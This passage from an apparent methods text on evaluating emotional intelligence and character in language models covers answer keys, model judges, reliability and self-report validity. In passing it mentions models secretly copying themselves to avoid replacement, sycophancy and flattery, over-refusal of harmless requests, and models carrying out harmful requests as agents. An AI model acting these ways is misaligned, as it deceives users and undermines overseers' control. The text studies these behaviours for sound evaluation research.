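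Mayer, Salovey and colleagues replied the same year in *Emotional Intelligence as a Standard Intelligence*. They traced the 0.26 to the way the critics had transformed the data. Before that, the overall agreement was 0.48, and the disagreement was mostly about perceiving emotions, where the keys hardly agreed (0.02). On the other three branches, the correlations ran from 0.43 to 0.78. They also conceded that two authors answering a long test were unlikely to produce the best expert key. When they scored more than 2,000 people on the MSCEIT with a new key from 21 experts, the results correlated 0.98 with consensus scores.

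Mayer and his co-authors also argued that experts and crowds should agree, because emotional meanings arise between people and an expert on emotion learns them largely by studying how people in general react. A physicist, by contrast, can overrule the public, because heavy and light objects fall at the same rate whatever people believe. They admitted that there may be exceptions. For instance, most people would guess that a bully is unhappy with himself, but research at the time suggested that bullies tend to think well of themselves. They answered the charge of conformity by saying that finding the accepted meaning of a feeling is no more conformist than understanding a story correctly. Even a novelist who expresses grief in a new way, for example, has to know how readers will react.

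The correlation of 0.98 between the two keys resolves the earlier disagreement, at least for the newer test. It doesn't show that either key is right, because experts who learned about emotions in the same culture as everyone else may share that culture's mistakes. Wilhelm also held that agreement between the keys was not enough to justify them. In a rejoinder, *Slow Down, You Move Too Fast* (2001), the critics accepted that the keys now agreed better, but objected that groups differ in what they consider normal social behaviour. Mayer's team had left the question of culture open.

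*Measuring Emotional Intelligence With the MSCEIT V2.0* (Mayer, Salovey and colleagues, 2003) provided better evidence for expertise. The 21 experts agreed with one another more than the 2,112 ordinary test-takers did, particularly on questions where research gives clearer answers. This pattern rules out random guessing, but it could result from a shared professional education.

Legree, Psotka and colleagues (2005), in *Using Consensus Based Measurement to Assess Emotional Intelligence*, make the best case for trusting a crowd. They imagine someone writing an American vocabulary test before Noah Webster had published his dictionary. Professors at Oxford would have been poor judges of "skunk" and "hickory", and a survey of ordinary American speakers would have given a better key. The method works, they say, if learning about a subject only makes people's answers scatter less around the same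 centre, because the errors of a large crowd then cancel out and its average matches the experts'. But if learning moves the centre, a larger crowd only gives a more exact estimate of the wrong answer. A tester can check whether the centre moves by comparing the crowd's average on each question with that of a modest panel of experts.

The revised MSCEIT replaced both consensus keys with "veridical scoring", in which experts consult research and discuss their answers before agreeing on a key. Eight psychologists from four continents received manuals of 12 to 22 pages summarising the research on each of the four areas. They marked every option on 159 questions as worth full, partial or no credit, then discussed their disagreements, with four of them meeting in person. They discarded six questions that lacked a clear answer. This is the most defensible of the MSCEIT's keys, because someone who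 disputes an answer can ask which findings support it. The drawback is that it excludes questions on which informed people disagree, and those may include some of the situations in which emotional judgment matters most.

### From answer keys to model judges

Builders of AI benchmarks have faced the same choice, usually with less argument. In SECEU, a 2023 test of emotional understanding for people and models, test-takers read about a situation and divide ten points among four emotions. The answer key is the average of a crowd's answers. That average can be an answer nobody gave. If half the crowd puts all ten points on anger and the other half puts them all on sadness, a model scores best by splitting its points evenly between the two.

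Paech (2023), who introduced EQ-Bench, criticised SECEU's key and wrote his own. The original EQ-Bench has 60 questions in English. In each, the model reads a dialogue and rates how intensely one character will feel each of four emotions. The program rescales the four ratings so that they add up to 10, compares them with the key, and subtracts the total difference from 10:

$$\text{score} = 10 - \sum_{i=1}^{4} |m_i - k_i|$$

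Here $m_i$ is the model's rescaled rating for an emotion and $k_i$ is the key's. The published example scores 6 out of 10, so the model's ratings differed from the key by 4 points in total. For example, the key for a humiliated character might be 5 for shame, 3 for anger, 2 for surprise and 0 for relief. A model whose rescaled ratings are 3, 4, 3 and 0 would differ from the key by 2, 1, 1 and 0, and score 6.

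Because the formula rescales the ratings, a model that rates every feeling as faint can score the same as one that rates every feeling as overwhelming. A model that always gives the four emotions equal ratings would earn 4 points on this imaginary question without reading the dialogue, so a score of 6 is only 2 points above that baseline.

A high score on this version means that a model agrees with one author about fictional characters. His answer key can hardly be arbitrary, since scores had a 0.97 correlation with results on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge. But that correlation also raises doubts about whether the test measures anything MMLU doesn't. Anyone who disputes an answer can at least look it up in the key.

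That is harder with the third version. EQ-Bench 3 puts models through difficult role-plays and has a model judge grade what they write. In spring 2025 the judge was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7. For the rubric score, the judge marks each conversation from 0 to 20 on several criteria. For the pairwise rating, it compares two models' conversations on the same scenario, using eight criteria that include demonstrated empathy, depth of insight, and validation or challenge that suits the scene. Version 4 also relies on a model judge and pairwise ratings.

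The pairwise ratings rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning wins and losses into a ranking. In its simplest form, the chance that model A beats model B depends only on the gap between their strengths:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(\theta_A - \theta_B)$$

The function σ is the same rising curve as in the formulas for ability and propensity, and θ is now a model's strength according to the judge. EQ-Bench reports strengths as Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. On the conventional Elo scale, a lead of 100 points corresponds to winning about 64% of comparisons and a lead of 400 to about 91%. These ratings only compare models with each other, so they would not change if all the models became equally more considerate. If every model flattered its users, the one that did it best might still rank first.

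EQ-Bench 3 also displays columns for traits such as "Warm", "Empathy" and "Moralising", but these do not count towards the Elo score. The ranking depends on the eight criteria and how the judge tends to apply them. Under one criterion, a response should offer validation or challenge as the scene requires, and the judge decides which is needed. The MSCEIT's answer key had the same problem, but EQ-Bench 3 has no written answers.

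### Whether judges agree about empathy

*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) tested how well model judges match experts. The study used 200 text conversations in which one side describes a personal problem and the other tries to help. Three experts rated the conversations using four published or newly written scoring guides with 21 questions in total, producing 3,150 ratings. Three models supplied the same number, and crowdworkers supplied 2,844.

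The researchers measured agreement with weighted kappa, on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance, 1 is perfect agreement, and large disagreements count more than small ones. Median agreement was 0.58 between pairs of experts and 0.60 between the experts and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The crowdworkers were less reliable. The experts also tended to agree with the model on the same questions where they agreed with each other. Across the 21 questions, agreement among experts correlated 0.67 with agreement between experts and the model, but only 0.17 with agreement between experts and the crowd.

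These results support using a model judge in place of a crowd, but they don't show that the model is better than an expert, because the comparison slightly favours the model. Kumar's team compared each expert with another single expert, but compared the model with the median of all three, which is less noisy. People wrote the supportive replies in these conversations. Replies from leading models probably differ less from one another, and judges find it harder to agree about small differences.

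Agreement among experts varied widely by question. It was 0.77 on how much practical advice a reply gave and 0.76 on whether it explored the other person's experiences, but only 0.29 on whether it communicated an understanding of those experiences and feelings. Raters can see advice or a question in the text, but they have to guess at understanding. Because understanding is closer to what most people mean by empathy, a builder who keeps only the reliable questions will get a more consistent score for something narrower, and should rename it accordingly.

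Experts and model judges don't receive the reply themselves, and the person who does may disagree with them. A benchmark can use that person's view as the answer key, which is target scoring again. In *Introducing AttuneBench*, 5 of 11 models ranked replies, on average, in the opposite order to participants' preferences.

### Rating a reply and choosing its source

Even the recipient's view depends on what the researcher asks. Penn State's *Q&A* (2026) describes experiments in which people rated AI replies as more empathetic than human replies and said the AI replies made them feel more heard, cared for and validated. AI usually received higher ratings even in a study where the human replies came from trained crisis responders. Yet when participants could choose whom to receive empathy from, they tended to choose a human. The psychologists Daryl Cameron and Joshua Wenger call this the AI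 empathy choice paradox.

The ratings are evidence that readers find these words more empathetic, and the choices are evidence that people value empathy more when it comes from a person. Both can be true, just as someone may prefer a friend's clumsy note to a well-written card from a shop. Neither measure shows whether the recipient was better off a week later. A company that uses ratings to advertise its model as "more empathetic than humans" should say that its evidence is about the writing.

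The choice between a human and an AI also doesn't help much in ranking models, since every model in the table is an AI. A builder who wants evidence from choices could let people talk to two unnamed models and see which one they go back to, but that may reward flattery too. The experiments also had people choose directly between a human and an AI, but as Wenger points out, people may turn to AI when no human is available.

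Participants thought that more effort had gone into the AI replies, and the more effort they saw in a reply, the more empathetic they found it. Wenger says it is unclear whether they perceived effort or answered as if the AI were a person. Either way, long, detailed replies can look like hard work, and a model can produce them easily.

### Checking a key or a judge

The simplest check is to swap the judge. The tester saves all the models' answers, has judges from several companies grade them, and compares the resulting rankings. If one company's models rise whenever that company's judge does the grading, the ranking partly reflects the judge's bias toward related models. Rankings that stay stable could still reflect biases the judges share. The three judges in Kumar's study came from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and agreed with one another about as well as the experts did (a median of 0.60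 against 0.55 on a related scale), but models trained on similar text may have similar biases. Human experts should therefore grade a sample of the same answers, including some from the strongest models. A reasonable standard is that, on each question, the judge agrees with each expert at least as well as the experts agree among themselves.

Length needs its own check. Paech quotes a warning from AlpacaEval, an automatic ranking of chat models, about judges' preference for longer outputs, and human raters of empathy have a similar weakness. A tester can set every model the same word limit, or compare only replies of similar length. A third option is to add length to the Bradley–Terry formula:

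$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(\theta_A - \theta_B + \beta \ln(L_A / L_B)\big)$$

$L_A$ and $L_B$ are the lengths of the two replies, and β shows how strongly the judge favours the longer one. If β is 0.7, a reply twice as long as an equally good one wins about 62% of the time. The tester should publish the ranking with and without this correction, because some replies are longer for good reason, for example because they include a question about whether the grieving tenant has checked her lease.

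Blinding raters to the source of a reply separates their reaction to the reply from their reaction to its author. To measure the effect of the label, the tester shows the same reply to two groups, tells one that a person wrote it and the other that an AI did, and compares the ratings. With a model judge, the tester removes company names and phrases such as "as an AI", and presents each pair of replies in both orders in case the judge favours the first one.

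The last check for an empathy benchmark is to score a fake model that answers every message by saying how hard that must be and that the user's feelings are completely valid. If it scores well, the benchmark rewards validation whether or not the situation calls for it.

A safety benchmark shows how badly this can go. R-Judge asks models to read 571 records of AI agents at work and decide whether each is unsafe. Its main score is F1, which combines precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct) and recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches). Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, calculated what a program would get by answering "unsafe" every time. It catches every unsafe record, so its recall is 1. Its precision equals π, the share of records that are in fact unsafe, which is 52.7%. The score is then

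$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2\pi}{1+\pi} = \frac{1.054}{1.527} \approx 0.690$$

That beats five of the 21 models that Wang's team tested, all of which could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree. OpenAI's o3-mini correctly cleared 97% of the harmless records, more than any other model, but scored only 0.012 higher than the program that cleared none.

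A constant answer can score even higher on an empathy benchmark if most of the messages come from people in distress. Suppose validation is the right response to 80% of messages and the benchmark uses F1 to score whether models validate when they should. A model that always validates gets 0.89. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on messages that call for validation and messages that don't, is only 0.5, the same as random guessing. Wang and colleagues found that a constant answer also gets a balanced accuracy of 0.5 on R-Judge. Balanced accuracy requires both kinds of message, which is another reason to include some for which validation is wrong, such as one from a user who wants support for a plan to stop taking prescribed medicine. With pairwise ratings, the tester can include the fake model in the comparisons and publish its Elo score, so that readers can see how far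 above it each real model scores.

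## Using human tests and questionnaires on language models

A benchmark builder can avoid writing an answer key by borrowing a test that psychologists have already validated. The test comes with a key, published norms and years of evidence, but all of that evidence is about people. An eye chart measures eyesight because hardly anyone memorises the letters. Someone who had memorised them would pass even with poor eyesight, and earlier research on the chart wouldn't make that result valid. A language model may likewise reach the right answers on an emotional intelligence test in a way that people don't, so the builder has to check again what a model's score means.

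### What models score on emotional intelligence tests

Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, gave five ability tests to ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-o1, Copilot 365, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3. Each model took each test ten times. The human averages came from the tests' original validation studies, which had 112 to 200 participants, most of them students.

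| Test | What the test-taker does | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| STEM | Picks the most effective of four actions for someone in a distressing situation | 52% | 78% |
| STEU | Mostly picks the emotion that a situation is likely to cause | 60% | 78% |
| GEMOK-Blends | Infers from a longer story which two emotions a character feels | 67% | 85% |
| GECo Regulation | Picks the two thoughts they would have after a setback at work | 56% | 86% |
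| GECo Management | Picks what they would do about an upset colleague or client | 45% | 75% |

Overall, the models averaged 81% and the people 56%. The answer keys came from experts or from published theories of emotion and conflict. A high score therefore supports the claim that a model knows these norms and can apply them to a short story when given the possible answers.

Schlegel and colleagues suggest that language models can reliably deliver their best emotional understanding in every interaction. Their data can't support this, because they told the models to choose the correct answer, and upset users rarely give that instruction.

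A score on the GECo Regulation test means something different for a model than for a person. In one item, you have finished a big project and your boss complains that you neglected everything else. You are irritated, and you choose what to think about, such as the client's praise or the boss's constant unfairness. A person's choice may show how they handle irritation. A model has no boss and no project, so its choice shows only that it recognises which thoughts psychologists consider healthy. The models got their highest average, 86%, on this test, but that score should not be presented as skill in managing one's own emotions.

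The tests also did little to separate the models, whose averages ranged from 76% to 84%. These small differences are more useful for choosing between models than the 25-point gap between models and people.

In the second part of the project, the researchers gave ChatGPT-4 the right answers to the items it had missed, then had it write a new version of each test. In five studies, 467 people took an original test and its new version. Average difficulty was nearly the same (62% and 63% correct), but individual tests differed a great deal. People got 69% on a short form of the STEM and 93% on ChatGPT-4's version, but 68% on the original GEMOK-Blends and 47% on the new one. Scores on the old and new versions correlated 0.46 on average. Separate raters judged only 12% of the new scenarios to be close to an original, so the model was not simply paraphrasing. Writing a situation with plausible wrong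 answers is harder than picking the right answer, so the new tests are better evidence of the model's knowledge than its test scores.

### Measurement invariance

Comparing models with people requires *measurement invariance*, the condition that the same score means the same thing in two populations. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, define it as an unchanged mathematical relationship between the attribute and the observed answers. For a questionnaire item, psychologists usually write that relationship as

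$$x_i = \tau_i + \lambda_i \eta + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $x_i$ is the answer to item $i$ and $\eta$ is the level of the attribute. The loading $\lambda_i$ sets how much the answer rises with the attribute, the intercept $\tau_i$ is the expected answer when $\eta$ is zero, and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise.

Suppose an item about cooperation has a loading of 0.8. On a five-point scale, its intercept is 3 for people but 4.2 for models, because training has taught models to sound cooperative. A person and a model that both have an $\eta$ of zero will then answer 3 and 4.2, and a tester using the human formula will conclude that the model is 1.5 units more agreeable (1.2 divided by 0.8). If the loading for models were zero, a model's answer would carry no information about its agreeableness.

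Equal loadings alone give a weaker form called metric invariance. Comparing averages also requires equal intercepts. A tester can estimate loadings and intercepts separately for a sample of people and a sample of model answers, and reject invariance if they differ between the two by more than chance would explain. Sühr's team found that personality tests failed such checks. *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (2025) argues against using human tests on AI, but the failure doesn't justify a conclusion that strong, because a builder who only wants to compare models with one another needs a test that works the same way across models, whether or not it works that way in people. For that purpose, the human norms are useless and all evidence of validity has to come from models.

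For tests with right and wrong answers, the equivalent check is whether the items that people find hard are also hard for models, as they should be if the test works the same way in both populations. Across 105 items, Schlegel and colleagues found a correlation of 0.46 between the share of people and the share of models who answered each item correctly. They take this as a sign that people and models use the cues in the text in similar ways. That may be partly right, but this correlation leaves almost four fifths of the variation in difficulty unshared. The correlation is probably lower partly because the models got most items right, so item difficulty could vary little among them.

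Models may also score well because the test items were in their training data. Anyone can download the full item lists of the STEM, the STEU and GEMOK-Blends. The GECo Regulation items are copyrighted, yet the models outscored people by 30 points on that test, compared with 18 to 26 points on the three public ones. Memorisation is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result. The comparison is rough, since the tests differ in other ways and copyrighted text can also end up in training data. A model may also have read the theories behind the answer keys, but the tests are supposed to measure that kind of knowledge.

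Finally, a model's answers can change with the order of the options or the wording of the instructions. *An appraisal-based chain-of-emotion architecture for affective language model game agents* reports that GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, scored differently on the STEU depending on whether the prompt first asked it to appraise the situation. A score published for one prompt may therefore not hold for another.

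### Whether a model's self-description hangs together

Questionnaires are easier to make than ability tests because they need no answer key. But people can fake their answers, and the answers reflect self-image, which is one reason questionnaires agree so poorly with ability tests. Models have a similar problem because developers train them in how to talk about themselves. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared six models before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. After training, the models described themselves as more open, more agreeable and less neurotic, and most of their self-ratings varied less from run to run.

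In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) make the most thorough case for questionnaires. They gave 18 models 300-item and 44-item questionnaires on the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), along with 11 tests of related attributes. To vary the answers, they told each model to respond in keeping with a short self-description, such as one from an animal shelter worker who loves mushroom ravioli. They combined 50 descriptions with different instructions to get 1,250 sets of answers per model.

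They then applied the usual checks. The two questionnaires had to agree about each trait, and correlations between matching traits had to exceed those between different traits by at least 0.40 on average. Trait scores also had to correlate with the 11 other tests at least as strongly as they do in people. Larger models and those trained to follow instructions came closest to meeting these requirements.

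The statistics are careful, but each model's 1,250 sets of answers come from that one model playing 50 characters under varied instructions. Good results show that a model can stay in character across questionnaires, but not how it tends to behave without a character or whether one company's model is more agreeable than another's. Serapio-García and colleagues have a partial answer. When they used adjectives to set a trait at one of nine levels, the trait also showed in social media posts that the models wrote. This is evidence that prompts can steer a model's behavior beyond questionnaires, but not that the questionnaires measure its default tendencies.

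Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Psychometrics*, reached a favourable conclusion with a weaker design. They gave a 13-item survey about Amazon's product recommendations 500 times to each of four older models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, LLaMA-2 and LLaMA-3) and once to 248 people. The survey asks how useful the recommendations are, how easy they are to use, and whether the respondent intends to keep buying. Items on the same topic correlated strongly enough in every model except LLaMA-2, where one item about buying did not. All four models passed the test of discriminant validity, which required each topic to be more strongly related to its own items than to the other topics. In the test of predictive validity, ratings of usefulness and ease of use explained 18% to 44% of the variation in the models' stated intention to buy, compared with 60% in people.

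These figures are weak evidence of stable attributes in the models. To get varied answers, Li and colleagues assigned a random answer to the first question and had the model continue from there, with all its earlier answers in context. A model that only stays consistent with its earlier answers will produce well-behaved correlations under this procedure. The "predicted" outcome was another survey answer, not an actual purchase. In the human data, ease of use mattered about three times as much as usefulness, whereas usefulness mattered more in the data from all four models. Li's team still counted the models as matching people because every link was positive and statistically significant, which is a much looser standard than measurement invariance.

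### Self-description and behaviour

For a benchmark, it matters most whether models that describe themselves as kinder or more honest behave that way. Han and colleagues compared 12 models' questionnaire answers with their behaviour in tasks borrowed from psychology, including a card game that measures risk-taking and a sycophancy test that checked whether a model changed its answer to a moral dilemma after the user disagreed. Only about 24% of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the direction found in people, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Telling a model to be agreeable greatly raised its self-rated agreeableness but had little consistent effect on its sycophancy.

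Defenders can fairly object that a questionnaire could be useful even if its links to behavior differed in direction from those in people, as long as they were strong and stable. They can also point out that broad traits predict single acts poorly in people too, with correlations rarely above 0.20. A person's stated intention to do a specific thing predicts it much better, with a correlation of about 0.47.

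Many of the same researchers took up this second objection in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026). They asked 11 models about the exact behaviour that a task would test, such as whether they intended to turn over cards carefully in the task's card game. When the questions and the task came in the same conversation, the models' answers had an average correlation of 0.40 with their behaviour across risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty. Big Five scores predicted almost nothing under the same conditions.

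The better result depended heavily on giving the questionnaire and the task in the same conversation. When the researchers moved the task to a new conversation, the correlation for honesty (measured by how well a model's confidence held up on review) fell only from 0.67 to 0.53, but the correlation for sycophancy fell from 0.47 to −0.07. Just two of the 11 models kept a positive link overall. The models still described their sycophancy in similar terms, but their behaviour changed, which suggests that the questionnaire had been acting as an instruction. A tester who asks a model whether it is considerate and then tests its behaviour in the same chat may be measuring the effect of the question.

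Kocielnik's team calculated these correlations within each model, across 54 combinations of settings and prompts. A benchmark ranks models, so a comparison across models is more relevant. Contreras (2026) made such a comparison in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*. To address the complaint that human traits may not suit models, he wrote 300 items about things models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. He gave each item to 25 models 30 times, and the answers formed five dimensions with reliabilities of at least 0.93. He then had 151 people rate the models' replies to 20 ordinary prompts.

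The average correlation between the models' self-descriptions and human ratings was 0.09. The human ratings were noisy, but they agreed reasonably well with those of model judges (0.51), so there were real differences that the questionnaire could have detected. For guardedness, the trait that people rated most reliably, the correlation was −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while raters placed it slightly above average. Only verbosity showed a noticeable correlation (0.40), and even that was uncertain with 25 models.

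Contreras also found evidence that a model judge can make a questionnaire look more valid than human raters would. On responsiveness (adapting to and engaging with the user), models' self-descriptions correlated 0.53 with the model judges' ratings but 0.18 with people's. The difference only just reached statistical significance, so it needs to be replicated. If it holds up, the self-descriptions and the judges' ratings reflect an idea of a good assistant that people don't fully share.

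*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) is the study most closely related to empathy. The researchers turned statements from questionnaires on empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness into recommendations. For example, "I try to put myself in his shoes" became a recommendation that an upset person should try to do so. They built 2,262 scenarios from 155 such statements, and in each one a user must choose between an action that fits the statement and one that goes against it. Models answered in their own words, and a model judge recorded which action they recommended.

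The researchers compared how 25 models described themselves with what they advised in scenarios. They used only scenarios on which people were divided, so that an obviously right answer would not hide a model's own leaning. All the models rated themselves in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. This contrast alone is weak evidence of a mismatch, because the midpoint of a rating scale need not correspond to recommending the impulsive action in half of the invented scenarios. Stronger evidence is that the models' ranking on the questionnaires often differed from their ranking in the scenarios.

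On this evidence, a model's rating of its own empathy should not count towards an empathy score. A builder can still report it as a measure of how the model presents itself.

### From answers to agents

Even a model's good answers about how it would behave may not predict what it does when it can act. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue this in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* about safety tests that describe a situation and ask the model what it would do. An agent is a model connected to tools and memory by additional software. Compared with a model answering a questionnaire, an agent receives longer and messier input, chooses from far more actions, responds to the results over many steps, and often plans before acting.

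In their example, a model reads in a questionnaire that its company will replace it tomorrow and has to answer whether it would secretly copy itself. A real agent would have to notice the news of its replacement in an email among lunch plans and fire safety documents, and then think of copying itself without being given the option. They cite studies in which models refused harmful requests in chat but carried them out as agents.

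Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their evidence preliminary and accept that a well-made questionnaire could be valid for risks confined to chat. This exception matters for empathy benchmarks because comforting someone in a chat is much closer to the test than managing their affairs is. But if the grieving tenant lets an agent handle her email, a benchmark of written replies is little help in predicting whether the agent will send the landlord her promise to pay. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young suggest trying a test on models that researchers have deliberately trained to have the tendency it is meant to measure, since a test that fails to identify those models isn't measuring that tendency.

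### A procedure for borrowed tests

The builder should first check whether the models keep their ranking when the items are reworded. This takes two or three paraphrases of each item, with the options in different orders and every item in a new conversation. A rank correlation below about 0.8 between versions would be a reason not to publish a ranking. The builder should also check whether the ranking changes with the response format. When Contreras measured the same tendencies with rating scales and with multiple-choice scenarios, the two rankings of the models were unrelated (correlation −0.07).

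Reversed items can detect a model that agrees with whatever it reads. On a five-point scale, a model that gives 4 to "I notice when users are upset" should give about 2 to "I often miss signs that users are upset". If it gives 4 to both, it is agreeing regardless of content. The two answers should add up to about 6, so the average excess over 6 across many pairs measures this habit. On an ability test, the builder can ask for the least effective action instead of the most effective one. Reversal won't catch a model that always picks the answer that makes it look good, because that model will pass every pair.

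The builder then writes new items, keeps them unpublished, and gives both the old and new sets to people and models. Suppose people score 60% on the old items and 55% on the new ones, while models score 80% and 65%. The new items are 5 points harder for people, so the other 10 points of the models' drop suggest that the models had been trained on the old items. A model can draft the new set, but people have to try it out first, as the 93% on ChatGPT-4's version of the STEM shows.

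The last step is a matched behavioural task. For each questionnaire item, the builder writes ordinary requests in which the behaviour could appear, runs them in separate conversations, and has people rate the replies without seeing the questionnaire scores. The builder then correlates the two sets of scores across models. Noise limits how high this correlation can go:

$$r_{\max} = \sqrt{\text{reliability of the questionnaire} \times \text{reliability of the ratings}}$$

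With reliabilities of 0.95 and 0.50, the ceiling on the correlation is about 0.69, so an observed 0.35 is about half the maximum. With 25 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.40 to be statistically distinguishable from zero at the usual 5% level. If the ratings are reliable and the correlation is still near zero, the builder should drop the questionnaire and publish the behavioural scores.

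## Checking that a trait holds across prompts, situations and repeated runs

A model that receives the tenant's email twice may mention her father's death in one reply and leave it out of the other. If the bad news is a lost job instead, its manner may change again. A behavioural score has to be stable across repeated runs and across situations before we can test whether it measures anything new, since noise alone can make a score look distinct. A claim about character also requires the behaviour to hold in situations the benchmark left out.

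### Splitting the variation

Suppose several models answer the same set of scenarios, several times each, and a judge rates every reply for warmth. The ratings will differ for four reasons. Some models are warmer than others on average (model variance). Some scenarios draw warmer replies from every model (scenario variance). One model may be gentle about a death and brisk about a lost job, while another does the reverse (model-by-scenario interaction). Everything else is the residual, which includes changes from one run to the next and inconsistency in the judge.

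Psychologists call this way of dividing up error generalizability theory. As *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) explains, older methods lump all the error together. Reliability is then the model variance divided by itself plus whatever error remains after averaging:

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\sigma^2_m}{\sigma^2_m + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{ms}}{n_s} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_e}{n_s n_r}}$$

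Here $\sigma^2_m$ is the model variance, $\sigma^2_{ms}$ is the model-by-scenario interaction variance and $\sigma^2_e$ is the residual variance. The tester runs each of $n_s$ scenarios $n_r$ times. If these variances are 4, 6 and 10, one scenario run once gives a reliability of 4/(4 + 6 + 10) = 0.20. Twenty scenarios, each run once, give 4/(4 + 16/20) = 0.83.

Running one scenario twenty times uses the same number of replies but gives only 4/(4 + 6 + 0.5) = 0.38. More runs could not raise it above 0.40, because they average out the residual but do not reduce the interaction. A tester with a fixed number of replies should therefore usually add scenarios before adding runs.

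The formula does not include the scenario variance because every model faces the same scenarios, so an unusually sad set shifts all the scores together without changing the ranking. The scenario variance does matter for claims about a model's absolute score, such as "this model averages 8 out of 10 for warmth". If it is 5, the reliability of an absolute score over twenty scenarios is 4/(4 + 21/20) = 0.79.

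Statistics software for the analysis of variance prints a "mean square" for each source of variation, and the tester can calculate the variances from these. With twenty scenarios and three runs of each, the example would give mean squares of about 268 for models, 28 for the interaction and 10 for the residual. The interaction variance is then (28 − 10)/3 = 6, and the model variance is (268 − 28)/60 = 4. Separating the interaction from the residual requires at least two runs for each combination of model and scenario. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026), which divides its error terms in the same way, had only one observation per combination, so it could not separate its most complex interaction from the residual.

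The wording around a scenario also affects scores, and can affect them more than the other sources of variation do. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) examined probes, which are readings taken from a model's internal activity. The model accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in the reported number. Reliability was 0.018. Unlimited test items would have raised it only to 0.021, while unlimited prompt wordings would have raised it to 0.541. Probe readings are not empathy scores, but a builder can run the same analysis on an empathy benchmark by presenting each scenario with several prompt wordings.

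*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) examined scores closer to character, testing whether a model's standing on safety would hold when the benchmark or the scaffold (the software around the model) changed. With five models, four benchmarks and four scaffolds, the reliability was 0.25. The interaction between model and benchmark made up 58.8% of the random variance, so a model that looked safe on one benchmark often didn't on another. Using twelve benchmarks and eight scaffolds would raise the expected reliability only to 0.51. But the 95% confidence interval around the 0.25 ran from 0 to 0.88, so five models are too few to establish whether a score is reliable, let alone distinct.

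Published reliabilities usually look much better than this, partly because the usual coefficients describe only how precisely one particular set of items ranks test-takers. *How Reliable Are Psychological Measurements?* (2026) cautions that these coefficients are probably too high to apply to a new set of items. For instance, Contreras found high reliabilities for models' self-descriptions, but they don't show that 300 different items would have ranked the models the same way.

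### Whether people have consistent characters

Psychologists had the same problem with honesty in children. In studies published between 1928 and 1930, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave more than 10,000 American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie or steal without apparent risk. In some tests the children marked their own papers, not knowing that the researchers had already recorded the original answers. Children who cheated on one test were only a little more likely to cheat on another, with an average correlation of about 0.23 between single tests of honesty. Hartshorne and May concluded that honesty was mostly a collection of habits tied to particular situations.

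In 1968 Walter Mischel extended the challenge to personality traits in general. His book *Personality and Assessment* reviewed decades of research and found that correlations between measured traits and behaviour, or between behaviour in different situations, seldom exceeded about 0.30. He argued that if traits were as broad and stable as psychologists assumed, they should predict behaviour much better.

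Seymour Epstein replied in 1979 that psychologists had been trying to predict single acts, which are mostly noise. He had students record their feelings and behaviour every day for several weeks. One day's records were a poor guide to another's, but averages over about two weeks could correlate 0.80 or more. The same arithmetic applies here as to the twenty scenarios. If single honesty tests correlate 0.23 with each other, the average of nine of them has a reliability of about 0.73, so the children's results already supported Epstein's reply to Mischel.

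The low correlations support Mischel about what a person will do next, while the high ones support Epstein about what a person does on average, and both can be right about the same data. In the example with a model variance of 4, if two models' true averages differ by 2 points, or one standard deviation, the warmer model will get the higher rating in about 64% of single scenarios and in about 94% of comparisons that average over twenty scenarios. Someone choosing a model for thousands of conversations can therefore rely on the average, but the tenant gets only one reply, which the average predicts much less well.

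Mischel, working with Philip Peake in the early 1980s, replied that averaging over days mostly shows that people repeat themselves in the same situation. A student who takes neat notes on Monday will take neat notes on Thursday, but may still hand in essays late. Mischel and Peake found that conscientious behaviour was stable over time but much less consistent between situations. Similarly, repeated runs and paraphrased prompts can't support a claim about an AI's character unless the benchmark also varies the scenarios.

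In later work with Yuichi Shoda and Jack Wright, Mischel found patterns in this inconsistency. At a summer camp, one child might regularly turn aggressive when another child teased him but not when an adult told him off, while another child showed the opposite pattern. These profiles were stable enough to count as part of a child's personality. They support both Mischel's view that situations matter and the older view that people differ in lasting ways. In the formula, they are part of the interaction term, which counts as error only if the tester wants a single score. If a model is reliably kind about grief and reliably cold about debt, both results are worth publishing, because an average would not describe how it responds to either topic.

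Some situations also hide real differences. Careful and reckless drivers both stop at a red light, and a prompt that asks for a compassionate answer similarly makes language models behave more alike. A scenario in which every model behaves the same way adds nothing to the model variance.

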